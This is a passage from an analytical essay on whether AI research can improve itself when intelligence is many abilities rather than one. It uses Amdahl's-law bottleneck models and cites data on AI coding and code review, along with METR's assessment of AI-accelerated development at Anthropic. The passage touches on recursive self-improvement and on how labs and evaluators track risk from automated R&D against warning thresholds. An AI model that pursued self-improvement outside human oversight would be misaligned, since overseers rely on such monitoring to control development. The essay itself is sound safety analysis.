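Even this version measures ability on a single scale. To estimate the share of tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that a system can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. But the kind of research work may matter as well as its length, since the success of OpenAI's agents also varied widely from one kind to another. If some of that variation reflects separate skills, systems could still fail at some short tasks as their time horizons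 grow.

Undone tasks create the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad described, and Cunningham and colleagues show how it would limit software efficiency. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times more efficient cuts total compute to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency less than doubles, and it would never double however much that process improved. Someone who estimated r from the first few improvements might therefore wrongly expect a long series of doublings.

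## Can improvement feed on itself when abilities are many?

One reply to doubts that intelligence is a single ability is that the intelligence explosion argument also works for a bundle of abilities and is only slightly weaker. Chalmers allowed for this possibility by letting two capacities amplify each other. With many abilities, research output depends on several of them, and research improves some of them in turn. The loop continues only if research keeps improving the abilities that limit its output. How much weaker the argument becomes depends on how the abilities combine and how easily research can improve each one.

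### Two abilities

Suppose each research finding takes a person two hours, one to run an experiment and one to interpret the result. An AI system is x times as fast as a person at the first job and y times as fast at the second. It needs 1/x + 1/y hours for each finding, so its output compared with a person's is

output = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

| x (running experiments) | y (interpreting results) | Output |
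| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Output can't go above 2 while y stays at 1, however large x becomes, because interpreting each result still takes an hour. Thorstad described this kind of bottleneck, which engineers call Amdahl's law.

The loop also weakens well before output reaches the ceiling. A small percentage rise in x raises output by y / (x + y) times that percentage. When x and y are equal, making experiments 1% faster raises output by 0.5%, but when x is ten times y, it raises output by only 0.09%.

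These limits come from the assumption that every finding needs both jobs. If skill at one could fully replace skill at the other, output might be the average of x and y. Raising x alone to 10 would then give 5.5, and output would have no ceiling. The argument would be almost as strong, since improving any one ability would keep research growing.

### When growth resumes

Now suppose the system's research improves the system itself. Each round adds a total of 0.2 × output to x and y, and the researchers choose how to split this gain between them. The table shows output when they put all of it into x and when they split it equally.

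| Round | Everything into x | Half into each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 1.75 | 6.73 |
| 29 | 1.82 | 15.9 |

With equal division, output grows by 10% every round. This growth is exponential even though raising either of the two abilities does nothing for the other, so feedback doesn't need a general factor.

The researchers can also recover from the lopsided strategy. By round 29, x has reached 10 and y is still 1. If they then put everything into y, output rises from 1.82 to 10.3 in nine rounds, or about 21% a round. Growth is temporarily faster than under equal division because a small addition to y at first raises output 100 times as much as the same addition to x. Once x and y are equal, the researchers can divide the gains equally and growth returns to 10%. Because of the lopsided start, output passes 10 in round 38 instead of round 25.

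All of this assumes that y is as easy to raise as x. If the same effort raises y only a tenth as much, the researchers do best in the long run by spending about 76% of their effort on y, and growth falls from 10% a round to 2.3%. If research can't raise y at all, output never gets past 2.

The version of the argument that treats intelligence as one quantity avoids this problem, because research improves the same quantity it depends on. If there are many abilities, anyone making the argument has to show that research can improve every ability that research requires. The argument is only slightly weaker if research improves all of them about equally well, but much weaker if there is even one it barely improves.

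More training compute tends to raise many scores together, and abilities may help one another grow, as in mutualism. In either case, weaker abilities would improve without special effort. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore be right that a superintelligence doesn't require a single quantity, but the improvements still have to reach every ability that the work depends on.

### When people do the second job

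People can interpret results while AI systems are poor at it, which keeps y at 1. Output then reaches 1.82 only if the people who used to run experiments switch to interpreting results. If a team has ten people who can only run experiments and ten who can only interpret results, making experiments ten times faster adds uninterpreted results but doesn't increase the number of findings.

Software companies provide data on a similar problem. Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging them into the main program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer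 more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Their main estimate of AI's effect is lower, at 1.46 times. They compare each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, and remove changes that affected the whole company in a given month. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

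Reviewers struggled to keep up. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by having AI review pull requests too.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

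The company had in effect moved effort to the weaker ability, as in the example, and it did so within months. Whether this removed the bottleneck or just lowered the company's standards depends on how good the automated reviews were. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But He and colleagues note that these measures miss many defects, and their study did not measure the value of the extra code.

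A survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing more code. The survey can't rule out that AI review helps, because teams with the most code to review may be the most likely to adopt it.

At the same company, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. AI companies' research code is mostly recent, so their gains may be closer to 44%. But between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. An AI company that used its models this heavily would have less computing power left for experiments.

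### From code to releases

A pull request is still an early stage of making software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the later stages too. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar users one year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

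| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The company that He and colleagues studied doubled its pull requests, but if it followed the same pattern, its output of finished software would have risen by much less.

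Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means neither is a good replacement for the other. In the example with two equally important jobs, an elasticity that low would reduce the ceiling from 2 to 1.26.

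The number of releases may understate the gain, however, because developers may have put more into each release instead of releasing more often. App store data provide a partial check. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

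An AI company doesn't need customers to discover its research results, so that last obstacle wouldn't slow its research. Internal experiments also need less preparation than public releases. The figure of 0.25 therefore can't simply be applied to AI research, especially as the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. But research also has later stages that depend on earlier ones, and writing code faster is of limited use if researchers can't tell which results to trust.

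### The pace at Anthropic

Anthropic has described the same problem in its own work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the company's bottleneck. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company considers this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development attributable to AI, and that the model was still far from replacing research staff. These measures are better evidence about the feedback loop than a count of pull requests, because they cover AI development as a whole. But the result doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,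 puts the card's own estimate at a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

In November, after 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

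The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is still short of a doubling. METR also had newer data, including results from models that Anthropic had not released.

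They still disagree about how close Anthropic was to a worrying level of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

METR's estimate depends a lot on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across analyses, and 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. That matters more if there are many separate abilities, because the index could rise quickly while an ability it doesn't measure, such as judging which questions are worth asking, stayed the same and held research back.

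### Ceiling or continued growth?

Anthropic's staff think AI has helped them far more than the company's overall pace suggests. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, partly because staff answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

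A bottleneck is one possible reason for the gap between 12 and 1.9. In the two-job example, raising x to 12 with y at 1 gives an output of 1.85. The close match is a coincidence, since the example weights the two jobs equally only for simplicity. But the example still offers a way to test for a fixed bottleneck. Raising x from 6 to 12 increases output only from 1.71 to 1.85, and doubling x again would increase it only to 1.92. So if one part of research isn't improving, the overall pace should level off even while staff report larger and larger gains in their own work. If the pace keeps rising along with those reports, the other parts must be improving too, or must matter less than the example assumes.

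METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. thezvi notes that Anthropic's redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks.

The limiting abilities may be the harder ones to improve. Developers can easily train a model on mathematics or code because they can check its answers automatically and immediately. It may take months to learn whether a research question was worth asking, so each attempt provides much less to learn from. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for example, did well at engineering but badly at judgement. If judgement improves far more slowly than coding, AI research resembles the example in which y is ten times harder to raise, and growth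 continues at a much lower rate.

But judgement seems to be improving too, since newer models did better in Anthropic's next-step test, at least when Claude did the grading. Companies also have more reason to work on judgement as coding takes less time, because judgement then accounts for more of the remaining delay. They might train models on records of past research decisions, or find small experiments that reveal sooner which ideas are good. The many-ability version of the argument depends on whether such efforts succeed, and a strong general factor would make success more likely only if it reflected a cause that also improves judgement.
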